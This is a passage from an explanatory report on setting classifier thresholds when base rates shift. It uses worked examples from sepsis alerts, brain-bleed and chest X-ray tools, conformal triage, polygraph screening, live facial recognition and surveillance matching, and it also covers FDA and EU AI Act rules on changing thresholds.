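The standard error of the base rate is about 0.28 percentage points, almost all of it from the audit. Even if the audit finds no misses, there could still be up to 57 by the rule of three. The team therefore has to keep auditing and pool the results over time. It should store each case's sampling probability with its label, because that probability will change whenever the threshold or the audit budget does. Every case should have some chance of being audited, however low its score, because weighting cannot correct for cases that are never sampled.

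### Estimates that update with every case

Most estimators need a batch of cases, which *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) criticises because cases arrive one at a time in deployment and the base rate may change continuously. According to Hu and Barria, the first online method for prior shift dates from 2021, and later ones added theoretical guarantees on how closely the estimate can follow a changing base rate.

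Hu and Barria's own method is an online version of EM. In its simplest form, without their adjustable prior, it has two steps:

1. Correct the new case's probability for the current estimate of the base rate.
2. Move the estimate a small fraction of the way, called the *gain*, towards that probability.

If the estimate is 1% and the gain is 0.001, a case that scores 3 in the running example has a corrected probability of 36% and raises the estimate to 1.03%. A case that scores 0 lowers it by less than 0.001 percentage points.

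The gain determines how quickly the estimate reacts to change and how much it fluctuates with noise. The table shows both effects for small changes around a base rate of 1%, assuming the likelihood ratios are exact.

| Gain | Cases needed to close 63% of a gap | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 640 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 6,400 | 0.22 |
| 0.0001 | 64,000 | 0.07 |

The fastest setting is useless here because an error of 0.7 percentage points on an estimate of 1% would keep moving the threshold even when the base rate hadn't changed. At 1,000 cases a day, the middle setting takes about a week to react and is accurate enough to set a threshold. Hu and Barria prove that their method also has an inherent trade-off between speed and precision.

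In tests on photographs, the online version's estimates were up to 12% closer to the true class shares than those of earlier methods, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the batch version's were up to 40% closer. Updating with every case therefore improves accuracy less but needs far less computation. Neither result is much evidence of how the methods would perform on a single rare condition when the scores of cases with and without it overlap.

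More seriously, online EM, like the batch version, cannot detect when its assumptions fail. After an equipment change like the one in the last section, a threshold tied to the estimate would move in the wrong direction. In a high-stakes system, it seems wiser to use the online estimate to trigger a review and leave the threshold unchanged until the review is done.

### A rule for moving the threshold

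The following rule suits the running example. The numbers would differ elsewhere, but a team should write down its own before the first alarm.

1. **Minimum change.** Leave the threshold alone unless the estimated base rate is at least double or at most half the one it was set for, and the 95% interval excludes the old value. Smaller errors cost little, and frequent small moves make every later comparison harder.
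2. **Review.** Label a fresh random sample and compare the negatives' scores with the old ones. If they have moved, a base-rate correction is the wrong remedy. Otherwise, calculate the new threshold and the flags, confirmed positives and workload it should produce. A named person who is accountable for the errors then approves or rejects it.
3. **Limited step.** Change the assumed odds by no more than a factor of three at once, which moves the threshold by 0.55. A larger change needs a second approval.
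4. **Way back.** Keep the old threshold ready to restore, and state in advance which results would bring it back.

Confirmed positives are a much better signal than total flags for deciding whether to reverse a threshold change. Suppose the team lowers the threshold from 2.15 to 1.8 because it believes the base rate has doubled to 1%. If it is right, it should expect about 414 flags in the next 10,000 cases, including 58 confirmed positives. If the base rate is still 0.5%, it should expect about 387 flags, including 29 confirmed positives. The difference in total flags is well within the range of chance. Fewer than 43 confirmed positives would be a reasonable trigger for returning to 2.15.

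An emergency may justify changing the threshold before the base-rate estimate has a narrow interval, particularly when the base rate is rising and each miss does serious harm. The review can then take place after the change, with the old threshold returning on a set date unless someone renews the new one.

### Who may change a regulated product

The people who monitor the threshold in a regulated product may not be allowed to change it. In the US, manufacturers generally need a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Changing a threshold can easily qualify, because it trades misses against false alarms.

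A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer make planned changes to a device without applying to FDA again. The manufacturer describes the changes in its original application, and FDA reviews them along with the device. Congress put such plans into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued as final guidance in August 2025, recommends three parts: a description of each planned change, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks.

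Several of the 2024 text's recommendations apply directly to thresholds. The plan should specify whether software or a person makes the change, and FDA suggests limiting the range of automatic updates. The plan should also specify whether the change applies everywhere or only at certain sites, and which local conditions justify a site-specific change. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software for particular sites and updates the labelling to explain how the model accounts for local experience and prevalence. The plan should also state how the manufacturer will monitor performance after an update and whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

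Although the recommendations are not binding, a manufacturer must follow an authorised plan. If it departs from the plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded under US law. In the ventilator example, even using a reference standard other than the one in the protocol requires a new submission.

The acceptance criteria should allow for correct threshold changes that lower sensitivity. In another of FDA's examples, the manufacturer of an alarm for unstable patients may retrain the model to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original. A correct threshold change could fail that test. In the running example, when the base rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the correct threshold lowers sensitivity from 58% to 44%. A plan for base-rate changes would do better to state the formula that links the threshold to the base rate, the evidence needed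 for a new estimate, the range of thresholds allowed and a limit on expected cost.

Other regulators may follow. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) on 6 August. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, it covers how agencies might adopt such plans and what manufacturers should put in them. FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

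The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their lifetime, and their instructions must state that accuracy and how the provider measured it (Article 15). Providers must collect and analyse data on performance after sale (Article 72). Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and report risks to the provider (Article 26).

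A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a change that the provider planned for in the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification. A deployer that makes a substantial modification on its own takes on the provider's duties. A hospital or employer that wants to adjust a threshold to its own base rate should therefore check that the provider planned for such a change. Providers would help more by declaring sensitivity and false-positive rates at several thresholds than a single accuracy figure that holds at one base rate.

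Most of these duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them in July 2026. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

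The start date for Article 72, which covers monitoring after sale, is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new dates as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the accuracy and deployer duties. Article 72 is in a later chapter, where the general start date was 2 August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among those postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before the new dates.

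## Medical triage: base rates that differ by hospital and season

Triage means deciding which patients get attention first when staff can't see everyone at once. A classifier can move a brain scan to the top of a radiologist's list, interrupt a nurse with a warning, or clear a patient without further review. The harm from a mistake depends on the use. If a radiologist will read every scan anyway, a missed bleed causes a delay, but a patient who is wrongly cleared may not be checked again. Some systems therefore use two thresholds. They clear patients who score below the lower one, flag those who score above the upper one, and leave the rest for a person to decide.

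### Why base rates differ

An emergency department takes whoever arrives, a ward holds the patients doctors chose to admit, and a referral centre receives complicated cases from other hospitals. The base rate of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, varies widely with the mix of patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported sepsis in 2.2% of hospital visits at a safety-net hospital in Cleveland and 7.1% at a referral centre in Oregon. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reported it at three hospitals around Boston in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34 and 7.0% of stays by those over 69. Nearly three-quarters of the cases began within 12 hours of arrival, so the base rate also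 falls during a stay.

Infections come in waves, and COVID-19 was an extreme example. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) studied five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Sepsis caused by the virus occurred in 1.5% of all admissions but 28.2% of admissions with a positive COVID test.

The base rate also depends on what counts as a case. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes two versions of a bedside system that predicts when intensive-care patients will deteriorate. The older version was tested on whole admissions, 12.6% of which were positive. The newer one scores five-minute windows in cardiac intensive care, 4.4% of which are positive. It scores each patient 288 times a day, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about three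 false alarms a day for every stable patient. A threshold that worked for admissions can't be assumed to work for windows, and the odds correction can't convert it, because the patients and the prediction task have changed too.

Boulanger's study also gives reason to doubt that scores within each class stay the same across hospitals. The system reached an AUC of 0.767 using only 29 items about how staff documented and managed a patient, with no physiological measurements, compared with 0.816 for the full model. Removing those items lowered the AUC by only 0.007, so a hospital with different habits could leave them out.

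### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those stays.

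At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. The false-positive rate was 17%, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. The AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic reported. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, clinicians who reassessed patients every time the score passed 6 would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

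Epic replied that the study had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but the model missed two-thirds of cases even at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. The two sides also differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise.

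The counts also imply that, at Michigan's base rate, the threshold was worth using only if a missed case was between about 7 and 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Below 7, it would have been better to flag nobody, and above 17, to reassess every patient. At a hospital with the same error rates but a base rate of 2.2%, the range would be about 23 to 55. The two ranges don't overlap, so if both hospitals weighed the errors the same way, at least one of them would be wrong to use the threshold.

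### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at the same threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. The table compares the hospitals three weeks before and three weeks after their first COVID case.

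| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many relatively healthy patients. If none of those patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 14% without changing the number of alerts. The 410 extra alerts a day must have had another cause, such as sicker patients or COVID itself.

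The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show how many of the extra alerts were false. Whether an alert is false depends partly on what it is for. If hospitals want to find anyone whose organs are failing from an infection, many COVID patients are positives, so the base rate has risen and the threshold should fall. But many hospitals respond to a sepsis alert as if the infection were bacterial. If the aim is to find patients who need antibiotics, a COVID patient with organ failure can be a negative that looks like a positive, and the threshold should rise. The jump in alerts fits either case, so hospitals can't tell which way to move the threshold until they decide what they are looking for and check some flagged patients.

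### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 hospital visits, the new model did better at every site. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision was 7% to 14% for the original and 13% to 26% for the new model.

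| Health system | Base rate | Score that catches 60% | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 21 |

The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across systems, partly because each had tuned its own copy of the model. A hospital that used another's threshold could therefore get a very different sensitivity.

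The base rates in the table are lower than those quoted earlier because the study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, for whom the model has no reliable score. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

Precision doesn't follow the base rate in this table. With Michigan's error rates, MetroHealth's lower base rate would give a precision of 6%, but it was actually 20%. Michigan and Oregon, the two referral centres, had more complicated patients, and more of their sepsis cases began after the patient had left the emergency department, which makes them harder to predict. A user who corrected only for the base rate would have missed the difference in error rates, which had a larger effect on precision.

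The same thing happened within one population at the hospitals around Boston. Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned copy of the new model at a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Precision was 14% among patients over 69 and 23% among those under 34, even though the base rate was ten times as high in the older group, because the false-positive rate was 32% in the older group and 0.8% in the younger. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that age is one of the model's inputs, so the scores should already reflect at least some of older patients' higher risk. Correcting the odds again for each age group could count that risk twice.

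Tuttle and colleagues also show how much the results depend on whether the model is evaluated per stay or per prediction. Per stay, it had an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the precision to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, when each prediction was evaluated separately and sepsis had to appear within eight hours. Nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the per-prediction figures are closer to what they would see.

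### Brain bleeds and other scans

AI tools that detect brain bleeds have a much higher likelihood ratio. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies and found a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% for commercial systems, and 89% and 7% for research algorithms. From these figures, it calculated a precision of 50% to 61% among unselected emergency patients, which corresponds to a base rate of about 8%. In groups where 35% to 37% have a bleed, such as trauma patients, precision exceeded 85%.

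With the commercial systems' error rates, about 1 in 110 unflagged patients has a bleed when the base rate is 8%, compared with about 1 in 18 when it is 36%. Trauma teams can trust a flag more than other emergency staff can, but they should be less reassured when a patient isn't flagged.

These calculations also assume the error rates stay the same in both groups. Alhasan and colleagues found that sensitivity was 7% to 8% lower in clinics than on benchmark data, though this compares different studies rather than the same systems in both settings. Sensitivity was also lower for some dangerous kinds of bleed, such as those between the skull and the brain's outer lining, where it was 84.5%.

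A precision of 50% to 61% is still usable here, because the flag only changes the order in which radiologists read scans. In a department with 50 head scans a day and a base rate of 8%, a commercial system would raise about two false alarms a day.

Other findings on scans are rarer or harder to separate. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, tested two commercial tools at their makers' default thresholds. For collapsed lungs, precision was 38% with one tool and 4% with the other, although the sample had only 20 visible cases. All the patients had also had a CT scan at a referral centre, so the researchers expect lower precision where disease is less common. They couldn't recalibrate the tools because probabilities and adjustable thresholds weren't available for both. Without these, a hospital can't adjust a tool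 to its own base rate, even if it knows that rate exactly.

### One cut-off for several arteries

Different base rates don't always call for different cut-offs, as shown by a model that reads X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, Harrabi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same cut-off for every artery segment, reporting severe narrowing based on a predicted probability of 0.50. In the six segments that accounted for most of the serious misses, the base rate ranged from 7.7% to 21.5%, sensitivity from 39% to 62%, and precision from 58% to 74%.

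If the probabilities were calibrated and each type of error did the same harm in every segment, one probability threshold would work for all segments. But a cut-off of 0.50 is appropriate only if a missed narrowing is no worse than a false flag. That is hard to defend for the left main artery, which supplies much of the heart. The model's probabilities were also too extreme.

In the left main artery, where the base rate was 7.7%, a lower cut-off raised sensitivity from 51% to 87% but reduced precision from 68% to 32%. Per 1,000 patients, that is about 28 more narrowings found and 124 more false flags, or about 4.5 false flags for each extra narrowing. The lower cut-off is therefore better if missing a narrowing there is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false flag. Cardiologists who reviewed reports without knowing who or what had written them judged 24% of the model's reports unacceptable,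 compared with 12% of the doctors' reports. Almost all of the model's unacceptable reports had missed a severe narrowing near the start of a major artery.

### Releasing patients without review

*Conformal prediction* turns a classifier's score into a set of possible labels for a case. It uses labelled cases to decide when a label is unlikely enough to leave out. If new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones, the set contains the true label at least as often as the user chooses, such as 90% of the time.

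A triage system can act on these sets. If the set contains only "no event", the system releases the patient, and if it contains only "event", it flags the patient for urgent attention. If it contains both labels or neither, a person decides. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, tested this approach on 123 lung-cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. The models came from another group of patients with a higher death rate. The test had three steps, each using different patients:

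1. Use 31 patients to match the average predicted risk to the new death rate, by adding a constant to every patient's log-odds.
2. Use another 31 to set the conformal threshold for 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the true label 90% of the time.
3. Apply the system to the remaining 61 and count the patients it releases who later died.

Li and colleagues repeated this with 200 random divisions of the patients. The table gives the average results for a model based on clinical data.

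| Method | Patients sent to a person | Deaths among released patients | Share of patients who died that the system released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No base-rate correction | 100% | none released | 0% |
| Base-rate correction, one threshold | 42.5% | 14.8% | 39% |
| Separate threshold for each class | 95.6% | 7.6% | 1.7% |

The base-rate correction cut the number of patients staff had to review by more than half, and overall coverage fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But coverage among patients who died fell from 100% to 61%, and the system released the other 39% without review.

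Overall coverage can meet its target even when coverage is low among patients who die, because most patients survive. Of every 100 patients, about 23 die and 77 survive, and 90% coverage allows ten errors. If all ten are among the patients who die, coverage in that group is about 56%. At base rates of 10% or less, the system could wrongly release every patient who will have the event and still meet its 90% target.

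The base-rate correction isn't wrong in itself. With a second model, based on features of the scans, the system released 41% of the patients who died, whether or not Li and colleagues applied the correction. The problem is that 90% coverage doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is. If a missed event is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary review, every patient with a risk above 4.8% should be reviewed, yet 14.8% of the released patients died. Releasing that group makes sense only if a missed event is less than about six times as bad as an unnecessary review.

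Setting a separate threshold for each class protects the patients who will have the event, but 90% coverage requires at least nine of them in the calibration group. A group of 31 patients had about seven on average. When a group had fewer than nine, the system released nobody, which is safe but saves no work. To have a 90% chance of including at least nine, the team would need 55 labelled patients at this base rate and about 1,300 at a base rate of 1%.

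Li and colleagues studied one small group of past patients and excluded those whose two-year outcome was unknown. The exact percentages may differ elsewhere, but the arithmetic of overall coverage still applies. A hospital should therefore count how many patients with the event its system releases before relying on a coverage figure.

### Missed emergencies and alarm fatigue

Missing an emergency can cause serious harm. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems than without them. Other improvements in care may explain part of this association, but it is a good reason not to switch alerts off just because most are false.

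A false alarm takes a few minutes to review, but the total harm grows faster than the number of false alarms. Staff who are already busy fall behind quickly. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is four times the length of one review when staff are busy 80% of the time, and nine times when they are busy 90% of the time. After many false alarms, staff also learn to ignore alerts, including real ones, a habit known as *alarm fatigue*. Boulanger cites findings that clinicians override between about half and 96% of medication safety alerts.

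This changes the best threshold. In the running example at a base rate of 1%, suppose staff ignore another 10 percentage points of alerts for every 100 false alarms per 10,000 cases. The total cost now includes the positives that the classifier flags but staff ignore.

| Threshold | False alarms | Positives flagged | Positives that staff act on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 356 | 58 | 37 | 1,610 |
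| 2.2 | 138 | 42 | 36 | 1,410 |

The higher threshold produces 16 fewer true alerts and 218 fewer false alarms, but staff act on only one fewer true alert. The rate at which staff stop responding is invented for this example. A hospital would have to measure its own rate by recording how often staff act on true alerts as the number of alerts changes.

An epidemic can lower the right threshold by making disease more common and raise it by overstretching staff, which makes each false alarm more harmful. If the odds of disease and the harm from each false alarm both double, the right threshold stays the same.

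Some hospitals already vary the threshold by setting. Aquino describes one that set off its Epic sepsis alert at a score of 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. The lower emergency department threshold makes sense if sepsis is more common soon after arrival, as it was in the Boston data. Hospitals can also vary the response by score. Research that Boulanger cites found that clinicians comply more often when only the most serious alerts interrupt them. A lower score could put a patient on a watchlist, which takes less attention than an alarm and so justifies a lower threshold.

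Muting repeat alerts for a few hours reduces their number but can also suppress important ones. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who later developed sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then muted the alerts closer to onset.

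## Security screening: very rare targets and second checks

Security staff look for spies, bombs and wanted people. These targets are deliberately hidden and may be rarer than one in a thousand, whereas sepsis, in the last section, affected a few patients in every hundred. One check is rarely enough at such low base rates, so most systems add a second, usually by a person.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

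A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while someone answers questions, and several US agencies have used it to screen their staff. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes an AUC of 0.90, better than the Council expected of any real polygraph, and compares two thresholds.

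| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspicious" | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| "Friendly" | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The friendly threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but calling every employee loyal would be correct for 99.9% of them. If half of the 10,000 people tested were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, between 83% and 98% of those who failed the same test would be guilty.

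Moving from the friendly threshold to the suspicious one catches six more spies and puts 1,559 more loyal employees under suspicion, or about 260 for each extra spy. The suspicious threshold is therefore the better of the two only if missing a spy is more than about 260 times as bad as wrongly suspecting an employee. If missing a spy is less than about 20 times as bad, the agency would do better without the test. Suspicion can do serious harm, and the National Research Council cites a commission's finding that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases that in practice left the officers suspended, sometimes for years.

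The National Research Council itself advised against choosing a policy by such a calculation. It thought the estimates were too weak and saw no common scale for comparing staff morale with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. That is a fair objection to calling any single threshold "correct", but whatever threshold an agency uses still implies some ratio, as the second section explained.

Passing the test is also very weak evidence that someone is not a spy. Before the test, one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and among those who pass at the friendly threshold, one in 1,245 is. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief in the agencies that passing clears a person. Real programmes seemed to use friendly thresholds, since only 3% of people in 8,784 Department of Defense counterintelligence examinations reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance.

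These figures are also optimistic because they depend on the test being as accurate in screening as it was in research. Nearly all the research used specific incidents, such as a mock theft, where the examiner can ask about a particular act. Screening questions are vaguer, and a trained spy may know how to control the reactions the machine records.

When targets are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Swets and colleagues mention a detector of plastic explosives in luggage with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, similar to the test in the first section's table of counts. The estimate for normal use was five million false alarms for each true one, which implies one bomb in about 95 million bags.

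### Thresholds that people try to evade

A friendly threshold, which flags few people, may still deter spies who don't know how few it flags. The National Research Council thought this likely but found little evidence on what strengthens or weakens the effect.

*Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, by Scurich, John and Burns, describes how US airport security deliberately makes selection for quicker screening uncertain. A low-risk score raises a passenger's chance of selection but doesn't guarantee it, so an attacker can't rely on a profile that always gets the lighter check. If attackers never adapted, this uncertainty would only add errors, because some passengers on each side of the best threshold would get the wrong kind of screening. It makes sense if the attackers it deters would have done more damage than those errors do.

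### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a police camera with the images on a watchlist, and alerts officers nearby when two faces are similar enough. A positive is a passer-by who is on the list. The software compares every face with every image, so if a single comparison has a small chance f of producing a false match,

expected false alerts ≈ faces scanned × images on the watchlist × f

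The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports results at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used. The system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. It raised a false alert for one face in 57,000 with a list of 1,800 images, and for one in 5,700 with a list of 18,000. Both rates correspond to about one false match per 100 million comparisons. A force that scanned a million faces would expect about 18 false alerts with the short list and 175 with the long one.

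The National Physical Laboratory scaled both rates down from a test with 180,000 images. Only three of the 401 volunteers in that test set off false alerts, so the true rates could be quite different. No volunteer set off a false alert at thresholds of 61 and above. If each volunteer is counted as one independent case, the rule of three shows only that the rate at those thresholds for an 18,000-image list is below about one in 1,300.

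A longer watchlist finds more people only if the people added to it walk past the camera. Adding names from the other end of the country produces false alerts and hardly any true ones. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a planned UK law would let police use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. This should keep the base rate up. The government also plans a watchdog and compulsory independent testing for bias.

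The College of Policing tells forces to set the threshold so that true alerts are as likely as possible while the number of false alerts stays acceptable to the senior officer responsible. It suggests a ceiling of one in 1,000 for false alerts but does not specify how to weigh them against missed matches. London's Metropolitan Police uses a threshold of at least 0.6, and typically 0.64, on its own system's scale, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Independent tests cited there found the system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at those settings.

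The ceiling is much too high to ensure good precision. It would allow 3,000 false alerts among three million faces, more than the number of true alerts the London cameras produced in a year.

### False alerts per face or per alert

The police usually divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives a false-positive rate, while their critics divide them by the number of alerts, which gives one minus precision. The table shows both measures for two sets of figures. The first row combines the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) with a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science office. The second row uses Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's account of a railway police pilot.

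| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police pilot | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The false-alert rate per face, which measures an innocent passer-by's risk, is the same in both rows. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how likely it is to be correct, and that depends on how many wanted people walk past. About one face in 1,500 produced a true alert in the first row. In the second none did, so by the rule of three the rate was probably below one in 110,000. The pilot is weak evidence about precision, because one alert isn't enough to tell a system that is always wrong from one that is wrong half the time. It is much better evidence that hardly anyone on the watchlist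 passed the cameras, or that the system failed to recognise those who did.

The Metropolitan Police's latest figure is 12 false alerts in a year, again from more than three million faces. The local news site South West Londoner reports that the share of the force's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

Both measures depend on which alerts are counted as true. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) reports that cameras in central Manchester scanned 40,766 faces on 12 December 2025 and raised 15 alerts. It lists 13 as confirmed true alerts, two as unconfirmed true alerts and none as false. If both unconfirmed alerts were wrong, 13% of that day's alerts were false.

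A true alert means only that the person is on the watchlist, which includes people under court-imposed conditions as well as people wanted for arrest. The London force's annual report recorded 2,077 alerts, which led to 962 arrests (46%). Big Brother Watch (2025) used the report to argue that police were not mainly finding serious wanted criminals.

Eight of the ten people in London's false alerts were black. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports the force's reply that the sample is very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the faces scanned belonged to black people. If the share was half, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about 5% of the time. If it was a quarter, that would happen about once in 2,400 times. The National Physical Laboratory found a significant difference between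 groups in the system it tested at a threshold of 50, but had too few false alerts at 55 to find one. Raising the threshold makes false alerts rarer for everyone, but also makes any remaining difference between groups harder to measure.

### Matching on many attributes

Some surveillance systems compare people against a list of suspicious facts rather than a photograph. They collect many facts about each person, such as places visited and payments made, and flag anyone who matches enough items on the list. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, calculates how many innocent people would match by coincidence.

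Suppose a system monitors 1,000 attributes and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000, and an innocent person matches five on average. The number of matches follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, so

chance of a false flag = P(Poisson(attributes × chance of each match) ≥ threshold)

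This comes to 0.0226%, or 226 false flags in a city of a million innocent people. If the city also contains ten real targets and the system catches them all, its precision is 4%. The number of false flags grows in proportion to the population, so with the same ten targets among ten million people, precision is 0.4%.

Adding attributes has a far larger effect. The table applies the formula to half and twice as many, with the threshold still at 15.

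| Attributes | Average matches by chance | False flags per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 226 |
| 2,000 | 10 | about 83,500 |

The same arithmetic applies to people whom the system watches more closely. Someone with twice as many chances to match has about 370 times the risk of a false flag, which is how Pollanen explains structural bias in such systems.

Pollanen concludes that beyond a certain scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure, but the calculation supports a narrower claim. "Failure" here means flagging at least one innocent person, which almost every useful screening system does. The table also keeps the threshold fixed while the data double. If the threshold doubled too, to 30, the system would flag only about one innocent person in four million, provided the attributes are independent. The model covers only innocent people, so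 it can't show whether the system would still catch any real targets, which depends on how many attributes they match. Correlation between attributes is the more serious problem. Someone who often visits one flagged street will probably visit the next one too, so 2,000 attributes may carry little more information than 1,000.

### A second check needs its own threshold

In two-stage screening, a cheap first check picks out the cases that get a more careful second one. The first check raises the base rate for the second. In the polygraph example, the suspicious threshold turns a population with one spy in 1,000 into a group of 1,606 people with one in 200. If the two checks make their mistakes independently,

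odds after two flags = odds before × likelihood ratio of the first flag × likelihood ratio of the second

The running example is a reasonable model of a security tool. Its classes are two standard deviations apart, and Scurich and colleagues place commonly used diagnostic tests between one and two. At a base rate of 0.1%, 100 of 100,000 cases are positive. A single check should use a threshold of 2.96.

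Suppose there are two independent checks of the same quality, and the first uses a threshold of 1.8. It sends 58 positives and about 3,590 negatives to the second check, where the base rate is therefore 1.6%. The formula for the running example gives a threshold of 1.57 for the second check.

| Policy | Positives caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
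| One check at 2.96 | 17 | 156 | 1,820 |
| Two checks, 1.8 then 2.96 | 10 | 6 | 1,810 |
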